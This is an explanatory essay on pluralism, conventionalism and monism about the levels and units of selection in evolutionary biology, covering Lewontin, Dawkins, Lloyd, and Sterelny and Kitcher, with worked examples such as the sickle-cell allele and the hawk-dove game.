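# Pluralism and conventionalism about levels of selection

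## What the levels of selection are and what is in dispute

The levels of selection are the levels of biological organization at which natural selection acts. Genes, cells, organisms, social groups and species are candidates. Darwin applied his theory mostly to individual organisms, and most explanations in biology still do. But a gene can spread because males with one copy of it pass it to more than half of their sperm, and a group can outlast neighbouring groups because its members help one another. Since the 1960s biologists have argued about how often selection acts below or above the level of the organism.

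Philosophers added a second dispute in the 1980s. Suppose one biologist describes a change in a population as selection among groups, and another describes the same change as selection among individuals. The dispute is over whether at least one of them must be mistaken. Several philosophers think neither is, and some of these think the two can disagree only about which description is more convenient.

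### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. The members of a population differ in their traits (variation). Members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thinks this may be the most cited summary.

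The philosopher Bourrat, in *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*, illustrates the conditions with imaginary zebras. Stripes keep biting flies away, so each zebra leaves as many offspring as it has stripes. Offspring have the same number of stripes as their parent. The average number of stripes therefore rises from one generation to the next.

The conditions are minimal. They do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission from parent to child would satisfy them as well as DNA would. They do not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria are growing in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster than the other, selection is under way. The conditions also do not restrict what the "individuals" can be. If some members of a collection leave more descendants than others, and the descendants resemble them, the next generation will contain more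 of their kind, and this is true of anything that varies, multiplies and passes on its differences.

Lewontin gave examples of selection at different levels. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues had copied RNA molecules in a test tube, where copying errors produced mutants. With a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis present, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1; without the chemical, both doubled every minute. In a tumour, selection acts among the cells of one body, since the cells that divide fastest crowd out the rest. For the higher levels, Lewontin replaced "individual" in the conditions with "population" or "species". He thought the logic was much stronger than the evidence, and complained that hardly anyone had directly verified selection at any level but the organism's.

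Lewontin states his conditions statistically. They require a correlation between parents and offspring, but they leave open why some types do better. Bourrat adds that the variation must cause or constitute the differences in fitness. Even then, the conditions do not guarantee a visible change, because another process can cancel the effect of selection. For example, if foals tended to have fewer stripes than their parents, the average number of stripes could stay the same even though selection favoured more.

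### Some genetics, with a mouse

A gene can come in different versions, called alleles. House mice, for example, carry either a normal allele or a variant called *t* at a certain place on a chromosome. Each mouse has two copies of the gene, one from each parent, and the pair is its genotype. A mouse with two copies of the same allele is a homozygote, and a mouse with two different alleles is a heterozygote. An allele's frequency is its share of all the copies of the gene in the population. If 20 mice out of 100 are heterozygotes and 5 are *t* homozygotes, then 30 of the population's 200 copies are *t*, a frequency of 15%. Fitness is reproductive success, usually the number of offspring an entity can expect to leave, so a sterile male has a fitness of zero. In biology, altruism is behaviour that raises the fitness of others and lowers the actor's own, whatever the actor's motives. A bird is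 an altruist in this sense if its alarm call saves the flock but draws the hawk to itself.

Lewontin found selection acting on the *t* allele in mice at three levels at once. Heterozygous males pass *t* on in more than half of their working sperm, which raises its frequency. Selection at the other two levels lowers it. Homozygotes die or are sterile, depending on the variant, and where the variant causes sterility, a small group can end up with only sterile males and die out, along with its copies of *t*.

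### Group selection before and after 1966

Sober (2024), in *Units of Selection*, credits Darwin with inventing the idea of group selection to explain altruism. According to Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, the founders of mathematical population genetics, Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright, each explored the idea briefly. In 1962 V. C. Wynne-Edwards developed it into a large theory, arguing that selection among groups had equipped animals to regulate their own reproduction and so keep their numbers in balance with their resources.

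The difficulty is that an animal that ignores the limit leaves more young than its restrained neighbours, so if the young inherit the tendency, restraint should dwindle inside every group. John Maynard Smith published a sharp critique in 1964, and George Williams published another in 1966. Williams also pointed out that a trait can be good for a group without having evolved for the group's sake. A herd of fast deer may escape wolves better than a herd of slow ones, but the herd's success is just the sum of the effects of selection on each deer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), by Elisabeth Lloyd, herself a critic of the pluralists, notes that even Williams accepted the *t* allele as a real case of group selection.

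Biologists came to favor explanations at lower levels. W. D. Hamilton had shown in 1963 and 1964 how altruism could evolve by what is now called kin selection, without any appeal to the good of the group. A costly act can spread if *rb* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the cost to the actor, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the two share the gene in question. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins went one level lower and treated the gene as the replicator, which passes on its structure through the generations, and organisms as its temporary vehicles.

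In 1982 Dawkins compared the choice between genes and organisms to a Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can be seen in either of two orientations, neither of which is the right one. Bourrat takes the comparison to mean that there is no fact about the level at which selection operates. This reading seems too strong. Dawkins thought one could switch at will between the organism's view and the gene's, but in the same year he called the argument over groups and organisms "a factual dispute" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

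Group selection came back in a more careful form. David Sloan Wilson's model of 1975 used temporary "trait groups", and its main idea, as Pigliucci summarizes it, is that altruists do worse than others within their group while groups with more altruists may leave more offspring. Some invented numbers show how both can be true. Take two groups of 100:

| | Altruists | Young per altruist | Selfish | Young per selfish individual | Altruists' share before | Altruists' share after |
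| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 80 | 3 | 20 | 4 | 80% | 75% |
| Group B | 20 | 1 | 80 | 2 | 20% | 11% |
| Both together | 100 | 2.6 | 100 | 2.4 | 50% | 52% |

The altruists' share falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole, because the group with most of the altruists also produces most of the young. This rise lasts only if the young disperse and form new groups that again differ in their make-up, since both groups would end up with only selfish members if they stayed separate.

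Sober and Wilson defended group selection at length in *Unto Others* (1998) and brought it to the attention of philosophers generally. Biologists who imposed selection on whole groups in the laboratory got rapid responses, so the complaint about missing evidence is much weaker than it was in 1970. None of this produced agreement. Krupp sets Dawkins's remark that people scatter the name "group selection" around "like confetti" beside the opposite complaint, that inclusive fitness theory (the general form of kin selection) has absorbed everything people used to call group selection.

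### Four claims that people run together

One reason why the argument is so hard to finish is that the two sides often get the same numbers. Take the table again. One biologist gives fitness to the groups (A leaves 320 young and B leaves 180) and then records how the young divide into altruists and selfish individuals inside each. Another gives fitness only to individuals and treats each one's companions as part of its environment. Averaged over those environments, an altruist leaves 2.6 young and a selfish individual 2.4. Both biologists arrive at 52%, and Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith showed in 2002 that the translation works for far more than one example. Any of four conclusions might seem to follow:

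1. The two models predict the same change.
2. Both models explain it.
3. Neither model is the uniquely correct account, because the two are equally correct.
4. No fact settles at which level selection acted.

Each claim takes in the one above it and adds something that could be false.

Two models that predict equally well may not explain equally well. Krupp borrows an example from a 1984 book by Sober, a toy with two chambers and a divider whose holes let small marbles through and hold large ones back. The large marbles are all white and the small ones all gray. Once the toy has been turned about for long enough, a model that mentions only colour correctly predicts where every marble ends up, although colour played no part in sorting them. Someone who distrusts the figure of 2.6 will say that it is like the colour of the marbles, because it gives the right result but hides the fact that altruists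 do worse than their neighbours in both groups. The second biologist can answer that an animal's companions affect its reproduction just as the weather does, and that nobody objects to averaging over the weather.

Even if both models explain the change, one might depend on the other for its explanation. Lloyd makes this objection to gene-level models in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argues that to build such a model, a biologist must first find out which organisms or groups are interactors, things that interact with their environment as wholes, and then redescribe the findings as facts about the genes' environment. A pluralist who claims the models are equally correct therefore needs an argument about causes as well as numbers. C. Kenneth Waters offered one in 1991, arguing that a biologist can correctly describe the causes of the same selection process at different levels.

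Even if the group-level and individual-level descriptions of a population are equally correct, there may still be a fact about the level at which selection acted. Selection may have acted at both levels in that population but not in some other. The claim that no fact settles the level rules out even this kind of fact, leaving only the question of which description is more useful.

Lewontin's conditions themselves supply a simple argument for this strongest claim. Bourrat puts his zebras into three herds of eight, with averages of 2, 4.5 and 6.5 stripes. Start with the cells. If a zebra leaves four offspring, that is formally equivalent to each of its cells leaving four, and since the cells carry the genes for stripes, they too vary, differ in fitness and pass the difference on. Now take the herds. Herds with more stripes on average produce more zebras and therefore, if a herd always has eight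 members, more herds. Bourrat makes inheritance between herds deliberately poor, by giving each new herd one zebra from an old herd and seven single-striped outsiders. The new herds still average 1.125, 1.4375 and 1.6875 stripes, in the same order as the herds they came from. (These figures treat the zebras within a herd as equally fertile. In a mixed herd the stripier ones would leave more of the young and push the average up a little.)

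Cells, zebras and herds all meet the three conditions at once, and Bourrat argues that the same is true of almost any case, apart from trivial exceptions such as herds that all have the same composition. Yet biologists say that selection acts on the zebras. If the three conditions were the only test, this would be just a habit of speech. Bourrat concludes that the conditions are nearly irrelevant to finding the level, and that a realist needs a further test. That seems right, because the zebra example shows that one popular criterion cannot pick out a level but does not rule out that another could.

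The names of the positions indicate how much of the list someone accepts, starting from the top. A monist may accept that the models share their predictions, and perhaps that both explain something, but holds that each selection process has exactly one level at which it is correctly described. Krupp, a monist, thinks that every trait has a proper level of selection, the "causally apt" one, because an adaptation that evolved through selection among groups should look different from one that evolved through selection among individuals. People punish free-riders, for instance, and they may do so because selection among groups produced a mechanism for it or because punishing helps them manage their own reputations.

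A pluralist accepts the claims up to and including equal correctness, and a conventionalist accepts the whole list. A realist about levels is anyone who rejects the last claim. Every monist is therefore a realist, and a pluralist who accepts nothing beyond equal correctness could apparently be one too.

Authors do not always use the words this way. In 1988 Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher called their position "pluralism" but explicitly connected it with antirealism, as *Pluralism, Antirealism, and the Units of Selection* points out while defending a rival monism. Two years later they wrote with Waters that asking about the real unit of selection is "an exercise in muddled metaphysics", a view that is conventionalism or very close to it. Other authors use "pluralism" for the view that selection acts at several levels in nature, as it does on the *t* allele. A monist can easily accept that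 view by counting three processes in the mice, each at one level.

Bourrat also blurs the distinctions in this list. He prefers the word "conventionalism" because "pluralism" is so ambiguous, and he counts as conventionalists those who have argued that kin selection and group selection are formally equivalent, including Kerr and Godfrey-Smith. But formal equivalence means only that the two descriptions make the same predictions. Krupp cites a later paper by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, from 2013, in support of the view that a trait does have a proper level of selection.

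## Four questions asked under the name "unit of selection"

The phrase "unit of selection" has caused at least as much confusion as "pluralism". Lloyd has argued since the early 1990s that people use it for four different questions, and that much of the quarrel comes from one side answering a question that the other side never asked. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy she separates them roughly like this:

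- Which entities pass on their structure through copies? (the replicator)
- Which entities interact with the environment in a way that makes some replicators leave more copies than others? (the interactor)
- Which entities benefit from the process in the long run? (the beneficiary)
- Which entities end up with the adaptations? (Lloyd calls this the "manifestor of adaptation"; "owner" is plainer.)

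A herd of deer can illustrate all four questions. Suppose that the deer's top speeds range from 50 to 60 kilometres an hour, that faster deer escape wolves more often, and that fawns grow up to resemble their parents in speed.

### Replicators and interactors

Dawkins's replicator is "any entity of which copies are made", and genes are the standard case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two distinctions he drew among replicators. A germ-line replicator, unlike a dead-end one, can be the ancestor of an endless line of copies. The DNA in a hen's egg is germ-line, whereas the DNA in her wing will die with her. An active replicator influences its own chances of spreading, while a passive one has no effect on the body. Dawkins was most interested in replicators that are both active and germ-line, such as the genes for speed in a deer's sperm or eggs, because he expected adaptations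 to exist for their preservation. The deer itself is not a replicator, because it mixes its genes with a mate's and the fawn is not a copy of either parent.

In 1980 the philosopher David Hull tightened the definition of a replicator to "an entity that passes on its structure directly in replication". He also noticed that genes have two roles in Dawkins's account, making copies of themselves and affecting how well those copies survive. They usually affect survival through a body, which Dawkins called a vehicle. A vehicle is a fairly discrete entity that houses replicators and can be seen as a machine for preserving and spreading them.

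Hull replaced the vehicle with the interactor, an entity that interacts directly with its environment "as a cohesive whole" and thereby makes replication differential. The deer fit this definition because a wolf chases a whole deer, and the outcome of the chase affects which genes reach the next generation.

Hull's concept of an interactor covers cases that Dawkins's concept of a vehicle excludes. Lloyd (2005) explains in *Why the Gene Will Not Return* that Dawkins meant vehicles to be things that replicators produce, which leaves no place for a gene that is itself an interactor. The *t* allele of house mice, which gets into more than 80% of a heterozygous male's sperm, is such a gene. In Hull's terms the allele is both a replicator and an interactor, and interactors can exist at any level from the gene to the species.

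Robert Brandon proposed in 1982 that biologists reserve "units of selection" for the debate about replicators and "levels of selection" for the debate about interactors. This would have prevented some confusion, but most writers still use the two phrases interchangeably.

### Beneficiaries and owners

Lloyd's question about the beneficiary concerns what benefits from selection in the long term. A fast deer benefits from its speed, but it will be dead in a few years, and its particular combination of genes breaks up when it breeds. An allele can persist for a very long time through its copies (strictly, as Lloyd points out, it is the copies that survive), so Dawkins named the replicator as the beneficiary. He also held that a beneficiary must start the causal chain that leads to the trait, and he thought that only replicators do. One could nominate the species or the lineage instead, though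 Lloyd has found nobody who does.

The question of which entity owns an adaptation is harder, because "adaptation" has two meanings. In the weaker sense, an adaptation is any trait that spread because of selection at the level in question. In the stronger sense, which Lloyd calls the engineering sense, selection must have accumulated changes that go beyond the original range of variation and amount to something like good design.

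Suppose wolves have hunted a herd of deer for some generations, and nearly all the deer can now run at close to 60 kilometres an hour. Fast deer have become more common, but none is faster than the fastest of its ancestors. Their speed is a product of selection but not yet an engineered adaptation. Lloyd's real example is the peppered moth, whose dark form already existed and became more common when industry changed its surroundings. If selection goes on to lengthen the deer's tendons and lighten their feet until they can run at 70, they will have an engineered adaptation, as the Galápagos finches did once selection had reshaped their beaks for particular seeds. That adaptation belongs to each deer and not to the herd, even though the herd is now fast.

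Sometimes a trait is an adaptation in one of the two senses but not in the other. C. H. Waddington selected fruit flies for a condition called bithorax, which alters the thorax. The result is an adaptation by definition in the weaker sense. Williams, who preferred the stronger sense, called it a disruption of development in 1966. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*, he later retracted this analysis but not his preference for the engineering definition.

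The owner of an adaptation can also be something larger than an organism. A honeybee worker may die from using her barbed sting, and she has few or no offspring who could benefit. Suárez and Lloyd (2023), in *Units of Selection*, treat the colony as the owner of this adaptation, because the sting protects the colony while harming the worker. The worker's own genes are mostly dead-end replicators, but the queen carries the same alleles, and they spread if well-defended colonies survive more raids.

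| | Replicator | Interactor | Long-term beneficiary, for Dawkins | Owner of an engineered adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deer with redesigned legs | Alleles | Deer | Lines of alleles | Deer |
| Dark peppered moths | Alleles | Moth | Lines of alleles | None |
| Barbed sting of honeybees | Alleles | Colony | Lines of alleles | Colony |

So if one biologist says the unit of selection in the herd is the gene and another says it is the deer, they may not disagree about anything. The table also shows that, on Dawkins's definition, the question about the beneficiary has the same answer in every row, so it cannot help distinguish one kind of selection from another.

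### How much of the dispute this dissolves

Separating these questions resolves most of the dispute between Dawkins and critics who thought he had replaced organisms with genes. Stephen Jay Gould objected in 1977 that selection acts directly on bodies, not on genes. Dawkins agreed, writing in 1982 that genes do not "literally face the cutting edge of natural selection" but their effects on bodies do. His own point was about "what we ought to mean when we talk about a unit of selection". Williams took a similar position in 1992, accepting interactors at levels from molecules to ecosystems but reserving the name "unit of selection" for replicators because they are the long-term beneficiaries.

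Dawkins sometimes claimed more. He wrote in *The Extended Phenotype* that his main purpose was to expose the weaknesses of "the whole vehicle concept". Lloyd thinks his arguments challenge only a narrower assumption, that an animal's behaviour always serves its own inclusive fitness. Her reading seems fair, because in the same book he allowed that there may be adaptations for the preservation of a group, and insisted only that genes are their basic beneficiaries. A biologist can accept this and still ask whether groups are interactors.

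The distinction between interactors and owners clarifies the argument over group selection even more. Wynne-Edwards had claimed that groups were both, and his critics attacked the two claims together. In 1976 Maynard Smith proposed what he called the ultimate test of group selection. If group selection is effective, populations with small groups, little migration and rapid extinction of groups infected by a selfish allele should show self-sacrificing or prudent behaviour more often than other populations. This tests for group adaptations. A population could fail it even if selection among groups was constantly changing the population, for example by favouring a trait that is also good for the individual.

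Chicken breeders found that selecting individual hens no longer improved egg-laying much, partly because the hens fought and many died. When they instead selected groups of hens that got along relatively well, productivity rose by as much as 60% in six generations. The groups were clearly interactors. Lloyd seems to count the outcome as a group adaptation too, but that is less certain. Six generations of breeding may have done little more than make peaceful hens common, as selection made dark moths common, and we can't tell from the egg figures alone whether anything new had accumulated.

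The best evidence for Lloyd's diagnosis is that Maynard Smith came to accept something like it. He wrote in 1987 that there had been semantic confusion about "group selection", for which he might be partly responsible. Because of Wynne-Edwards, he had come to take the phrase to imply that groups were isolated enough to evolve their own traits, so he was "for a long time bewildered" when David Sloan Wilson applied it to temporary trait groups. In 1985 Williams had also separated the questions. He granted that selection among populations must play some part in a species' evolution, but denied that selection above the level of the family mattered for the origin of adaptations.

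Palaeontologists repeated the confusion at the species level. In the early 1980s Elisabeth Vrba and others required a species to have an adaptation of its own before it could count as a unit of selection. By 1989 Vrba had dropped the requirement. The size of a species' geographic range can affect how long the species lasts and how often it splits into new ones, whether or not a large range counts as an adaptation.

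### One question or several?

Some philosophers think Lloyd distinguishes more questions than necessary. Godfrey-Smith wrote in 2009 that the question about units is not ambiguous, and that the units are "just the entities that make up a Darwinian population at that level". A Darwinian population is roughly a collection of things that meets Lewontin's conditions. Suárez and Lloyd call this approach the "unitary project" and their own the "disambiguating project".

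In *‘Units of selection’ is polysemous?*, a review of their book, Boucher (2024) sides mostly with Godfrey-Smith. He accepts that replicators, interactors and owners of adaptations differ, but denies that each must therefore be a unit of selection in its own sense. Gould, for instance, distinguished replicators from interactors and called only interactors units. Boucher adds that the owners of adaptations are a subset of the interactors, so counting them as a further type of unit is like counting dogs and mammals as two types of animal.

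Boucher is right that the roles do not by themselves give the phrase several meanings. But Lloyd's diagnosis of the old quarrels depends only on people having used the phrase for different things, and Maynard Smith's admission is good evidence that they did. Boucher's appeal to simplicity has some force on the separate question of how many meanings the phrase should have from now on.

The choice of meaning can affect what counts as a unit of selection. The Hawaiian bobtail squid houses luminous bacteria, which can also reproduce outside it. Godfrey-Smith denies that the squid and its bacteria together form a unit of selection, because he thinks the term should not be applied to things that do not reproduce. Someone who separates interacting with the environment from reproducing can say that the pair interacts as a whole with its environment, and leave open how its parts get into the next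 generation.

Lloyd's scheme has also changed. Suárez and Lloyd work with three roles, leaving out the beneficiary, though they allow for "perhaps four or more". They have also widened the replicator's role. James Griesemer had introduced the reproducer, which passes on some of its own material, as a dividing cell does, because accurate copying machinery is probably a product of selection, so selection cannot have required it from the start. The more recent reconstitutor re-forms in each generation without copying or shared material. Suárez and Lloyd treat the vampire bat together with its microbes as a reconstitutor for the habit of feeding on blood. Boucher objects that the reproducer adds little to Lewontin's conditions, which already required that things reproduce and pass on their differences. That seems true of the reproducer but not of the reconstitutor, since a bat and its microbes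 need not reproduce as one thing.

Neither approach has displaced the other. Prieto (2025), in *Individuality and selection redux*, builds on the three roles, which he groups as units of heredity, interaction and adaptation. He matches interaction to Lewontin's first two conditions (variation and differences in fitness) and heredity to the third. Adaptation enters only when selection has been repeated over generations. Prieto also argues that something can play one of these roles without being an individual in any significant sense. Biologists have begun to use the three roles too. *Multilevel selection theory informs context-dependent mycorrhizal functioning* (2026) applies them to fungi that live with plant roots, and finds it unclear whether any entity in the fungi's life history fills all three. By contrast, *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) requires a unit of selection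 to be an autonomous reproducer. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* (2026) still presents the debate as one question, with Lewontin's conditions as the usual answer.

### The dispute over interactors

In the earlier example of the two groups of altruists and selfish individuals, everyone can agree that genes are the replicators and that lines of genes are what lasts. Nobody has to claim that either group has an engineered adaptation. People can still disagree about whether the groups were interactors or only the individuals were, with their companions as part of the environment. Boucher thinks that only the individuals are interactors in such cases, and he quotes an earlier version of Lloyd's own encyclopedia entry in support.

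Hull's definition is little help because it is hard to say whether a temporary group is a cohesive whole. Several critics have called the notion of an interactor too vague for this reason. Lloyd replies that biologists identify interactors with precise statistical methods, such as a regression of an individual's fitness on its own trait and its group's trait. This reply only partly succeeds, because Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth, who brought that method into the debate, warned that it "alone cannot demonstrate causal relationships". A biologist still has to show that the group's trait caused the difference in fitness, and people who agree on every coefficient can disagree about that.

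The pluralists address the interactor question. Kitcher, Sterelny and Waters know that replicators are not interactors, so pointing this out does not answer them as it can answer a careless reader of Dawkins. They claim that a gene can take the interactor's role in all or nearly all cases of selection. This requires a broad view of a gene's environment, which has to include the other allele in the pair, the rest of the body and, where it matters, the group. Lloyd acknowledged in 2005 that these arguments set defenders of the gene directly against defenders of the group, and that her 2001 analysis had not examined them. She has since suggested in the encyclopedia that the pluralists rely, almost invisibly, on the idea that genes are the ultimate beneficiaries. Her earlier account seems better, because whether an allele can interact with an environment made up of other genes, bodies and groups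 does not depend on who ultimately benefits.

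## Sterelny and Kitcher's claim that a gene-level description is always available

The idea that a gene can be the interactor in nearly every case of selection owes a good deal to Dawkins's Necker cube analogy in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). He compared the gene-level and organism-level views of selection to the cube's two orientations, which are equally good ways of seeing the same drawing. In the preface to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, quoted in Jill Walker Rettberg's *change of vision*, he called the gene-level and organism-level views "two views of the same truth".

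Dawkins's comparison with the Necker cube is milder than his position in 1976. In the first edition of *The Selfish Gene*, he argued that the fundamental unit of selection is the gene, rather than the species, the group or even, strictly, the individual. The word "strictly" implies that people who name the individual are mistaken. The comparison drops that implication, because neither way of seeing the drawing is a mistake.

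Dawkins did not completely give up the claim that the gene has priority. In *The Extended Phenotype* he allowed that it is convenient to think of the effects of genes as packaged in vehicles such as organisms, but added that "this is not fundamentally necessary". This implies that biologists could do without the organism-level description but not the gene-level one, whereas the two ways of seeing a Necker cube are equally legitimate. Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, took its new message to be that biologists should "dissolve the vehicle altogether".

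By 1989 Dawkins thought that the Necker cube image had been "too cautious" because it suggests that the two views are equally good. He still held that no experiment could decide between them. But he now said the gene's-eye view was better, because a new way of seeing can start a climate of thinking in which people come up with theories they would otherwise have missed. He was claiming that the gene's-eye view is more fruitful, which leaves the two views equally true. He used the image again in *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, a later fantasy about a research centre that opens in 2032, where scientists study familiar phenomena from "different angles on a Necker cube".

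### Two kinds of genic selectionism

The claim that selection can always be described in terms of genes has to hold even for the cases that seem hardest to describe that way. Sterelny and Kitcher tried to give gene-level descriptions of such cases in *The Return of the Gene* (1988).

Sterelny and Kitcher call the general approach genic selectionism. It treats evolution by natural selection as a process in which alleles differ in properties that affect how many copies they leave. Everyone in the debate accepts that selection usually changes allele frequencies. Genic selectionists add that the alleles' own properties can explain the change.

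Sterelny and Kitcher found two versions of this in Dawkins. Monist genic selectionism holds that the gene-level description is the one correct description of every selection process. Pluralist genic selectionism, which they defend, holds that every selection process has several adequate descriptions, one of which is always at the level of the gene. They contrast it with what they call hierarchical monism, which holds that each selection process has one correct level of description, but that this level differs from case to case. A hierarchical monist might say that the *t* allele's success in sperm is selection among genes, and that the wolves' effect on the deer is selection among organisms. Sterelny and Kitcher would agree about the *t* allele, but they would say that a biologist can correctly describe the deer case in terms of either organisms or genes.

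Their pluralism is therefore lopsided from the beginning. It guarantees an adequate description to the gene and to nothing else.

### What a gene is for

Genic selectionists need to be able to say that an allele has an effect, which looks difficult because no allele makes a wing or an eye by itself. If what an allele does depends on thousands of other genes and on the weather, it may seem to have no effect of its own for selection to favour.

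Dawkins answered that selection works on differences. Science 2.0's *extended phenotype how richard dawkins got it wrong twice*, a hostile essay, quotes his discussion of the peppered moth. A moth needs hundreds of genes to have wings at all, and therefore to have dark ones. But the difference between a dark moth and a pale one can still come from a difference at one locus (a place on a chromosome), and selection works on that difference. Maynard Smith makes the same point about people in his review. He thinks it is meaningless to ask whether hair colour is genetic, because hair of any colour requires both genes and an environment. But we can ask whether the difference between a dark-haired person and a blond one is genetic, and it isn't if the difference comes from dye.

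The essay in Science 2.0 objects that a dark moth's survival benefits all of its genes, not just the gene for dark wings, because they all survive with it. This is true, but most of those genes are as common in pale moths as in dark ones, so their survival in one moth does not make them more common relative to rival alleles.

Sterelny and Kitcher use the point about differences to define when an allele is *for* a trait, relative to a particular partner allele and a particular environment. The locus must affect that kind of trait in the species, the environment must be a standard one, and organisms with both alleles must have the trait in that environment. This makes sense of Dawkins's notorious "gene for reading". If one allele causes a form of dyslexia and an alternative allele at the same locus does not, the alternative is a gene for reading, even though reading also requires schools, books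 and many other genes.

The definition also counts a gene's partner allele, the copy on the matching chromosome, as part of the gene's environment, just like the rest of the body. The rest of their argument depends on this step. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins had already compared genes to oarsmen. A good oarsman tends to win across the many crews he rows in, and his crewmates are conditions he has to cope with, like the wind.

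### Whether selection "sees" genes

Critics who share Gould's view that selection acts on bodies often say that it cannot act directly on genes. A bird, for example, eats a whole moth without detecting its DNA. The biologist Ernst Mayr wrote in 1997, in a passage that Science 2.0 quotes with approval, that a gene cannot be an object of selection because "there are no naked genes".

Robert Brandon had made the objection more precise in 1982. Suppose someone paints a pale moth dark. If it survives as well as a moth that is dark by inheritance, then anyone who knows a moth's colour learns nothing more about its chances of survival from its genes. In probability terms, the colour "screens off" the gene from survival. Brandon concluded that selection acts on the colour.

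Genic selectionists can accept what the example shows about moths. Dawkins had already agreed with Gould that genes act through bodies, and a cause that works through intermediate steps is still a cause. Factory chimneys also caused changes in moth populations, even though the birds that ate the moths were not responding to the factories themselves.

The screening-off argument also has a consequence that its proponents would not accept. Once a bird has overlooked a moth, whether it did so because of the moth's colour or a passing cloud makes no difference to how many offspring the moth leaves. Being overlooked therefore screens off colour, and being alive the next morning screens off being overlooked. If selection always acts on the cause closest to the outcome, it acts on survival itself and not on organisms or their traits. Brandon needs some other reason to stop at the organism when tracing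 the chain of causes.

Sterelny and Kitcher think that there is no such reason, and they use the spider's web to show why. Imagine that one allele leads a spider to build its web with a tighter mesh than its rival does. The chain of causes might look like this:

1. The allele alters the growth of the spider's nerves.
2. The spider moves differently while spinning.
3. The web has a tighter mesh.
4. The web holds more flies.
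5. The spider eats more and lays more eggs.
6. The next generation contains more copies of the allele.

A traditional biologist draws a line after the second step, counting the spider's behaviour as its phenotype and the web as something the spider has made in its environment. Dawkins draws it after the third step, because he counts the web as part of the gene's "extended phenotype". They do not disagree about any fact about spiders. According to Sterelny and Kitcher, no segment of such a chain is privileged as the place where selection really acts.

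Parasites make the line between phenotype and environment still harder to draw. Maynard Smith's review describes a worm, *Polymorphus paradoxus*, whose young live in freshwater shrimps but can develop further only if a duck eats the shrimp. Healthy shrimps stay near the bottom, but infected ones swim to the surface, where mallards are more likely to swallow them. We can say that the worm changes its environment (the shrimp), or that the shrimp's swimming is a phenotype of the worm's genes. The second description seems no less accurate than the first, even though it places the worm's phenotype in another animal.

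The argument is good so far, but Sterelny and Kitcher also conclude that monists are looking for "targets of selection" that do not exist. Lloyd reads this as a denial that there are any interactors, and she rejects it. Her complaint seems justified. Even if no link in the chain from the allele to its copies is privileged, there can be facts about which things pass along the chain together. A spider's legs and fangs survive or perish together, while two spiders on neighbouring webs need not. The two spiders remain separate whether we draw the boundary of the phenotype before or after the web. Sterelny and Kitcher have shown that this boundary is partly a matter of choice, as some philosophers think the geometry of space is, but that is not enough to show that there are no facts about interactors.

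### The sickle-cell case

The hardest examples for a gene-level account are ones in which the same allele helps some of its carriers and harms others. The best known is the sickle-cell allele, S, which affects haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. People with two copies of S have severe anaemia. People with one copy of S and one of the ordinary allele, A, are mostly healthy and have some protection against malaria that people with two copies of A lack. As an illustration, the fitnesses in a region with malaria might be 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS, where fitness is the chance of surviving to have children and all survivors have the same number of children.

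We naturally describe this case in terms of people. Suppose 20% of the alleles in the population are S and people mate at random. Among 10,000 newborns there will be 6,400 AA, 3,200 AS and 400 SS. Of these, 5,760 AA, 3,200 AS and 80 SS survive. The survivors have 18,080 copies of the gene between them, and 3,360 of these are S. The frequency of S has fallen from 20% to 18.6% because so many of the SS children died.

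In Sterelny and Kitcher's version, the individuals are copies of alleles. Each copy lives in one of two allelic environments, depending on whether its partner is A or S. The newborns contain 4,000 copies of S. Of these, 3,200 have A as a partner and all survive, while 800 have S as a partner and only 160 survive, so the average fitness of S is 3,360/4,000, or 0.84. There are 16,000 copies of A. The 12,800 with A as a partner survive at a rate of 0.9, and the 3,200 with S as a partner all survive, so the average fitness of A is 0.92. Because S has a slightly lower average fitness than A, it becomes rarer, and its new frequency is again 18.6%.

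The average fitness of each allele depends on how common S is:

| | Beside A | Beside S | Average when S is at 5% | Average when S is at 11.1% | Average when S is at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.911 | 0.92 |
| A copy of S | 1 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.911 | 0.84 |

When S is rare, nearly all its copies have an A beside them, and S spreads. When it is common, too many of its copies meet each other. The two alleles do equally well when S has a frequency *q* at which

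0.9(1 − *q*) + *q* = (1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*

The solution is *q* = 1/9, or about 0.11. Both alleles then have an average fitness of about 0.91. The calculation with genotypes must give the same resting point because both calculations use the same three numbers.

Elliott Sober and Richard Lewontin had discussed this kind of case in 1982. They agreed that one can assign a fitness to each allele and predict the right frequencies. But they called these fitnesses artifacts, because a child's survival depends on its pair of alleles, so S has no constant effect that an average could measure.

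Sterelny and Kitcher reply that biologists accept the same kind of arithmetic elsewhere. In Maynard Smith's model of animal contests, hawks always fight over food and doves always back down. Suppose the food adds 4 units of fitness and an injury subtracts 10. Two doves share the food and get 2 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets all 4 and the dove gets nothing. Two hawks fight, and since each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10, each gets −3 on average. The better strategy therefore depends on the opponent, since a hawk gets more than a dove would against a dove, but less than a dove would against a hawk. The population settles at 40% hawks, where both strategies average 1.2.

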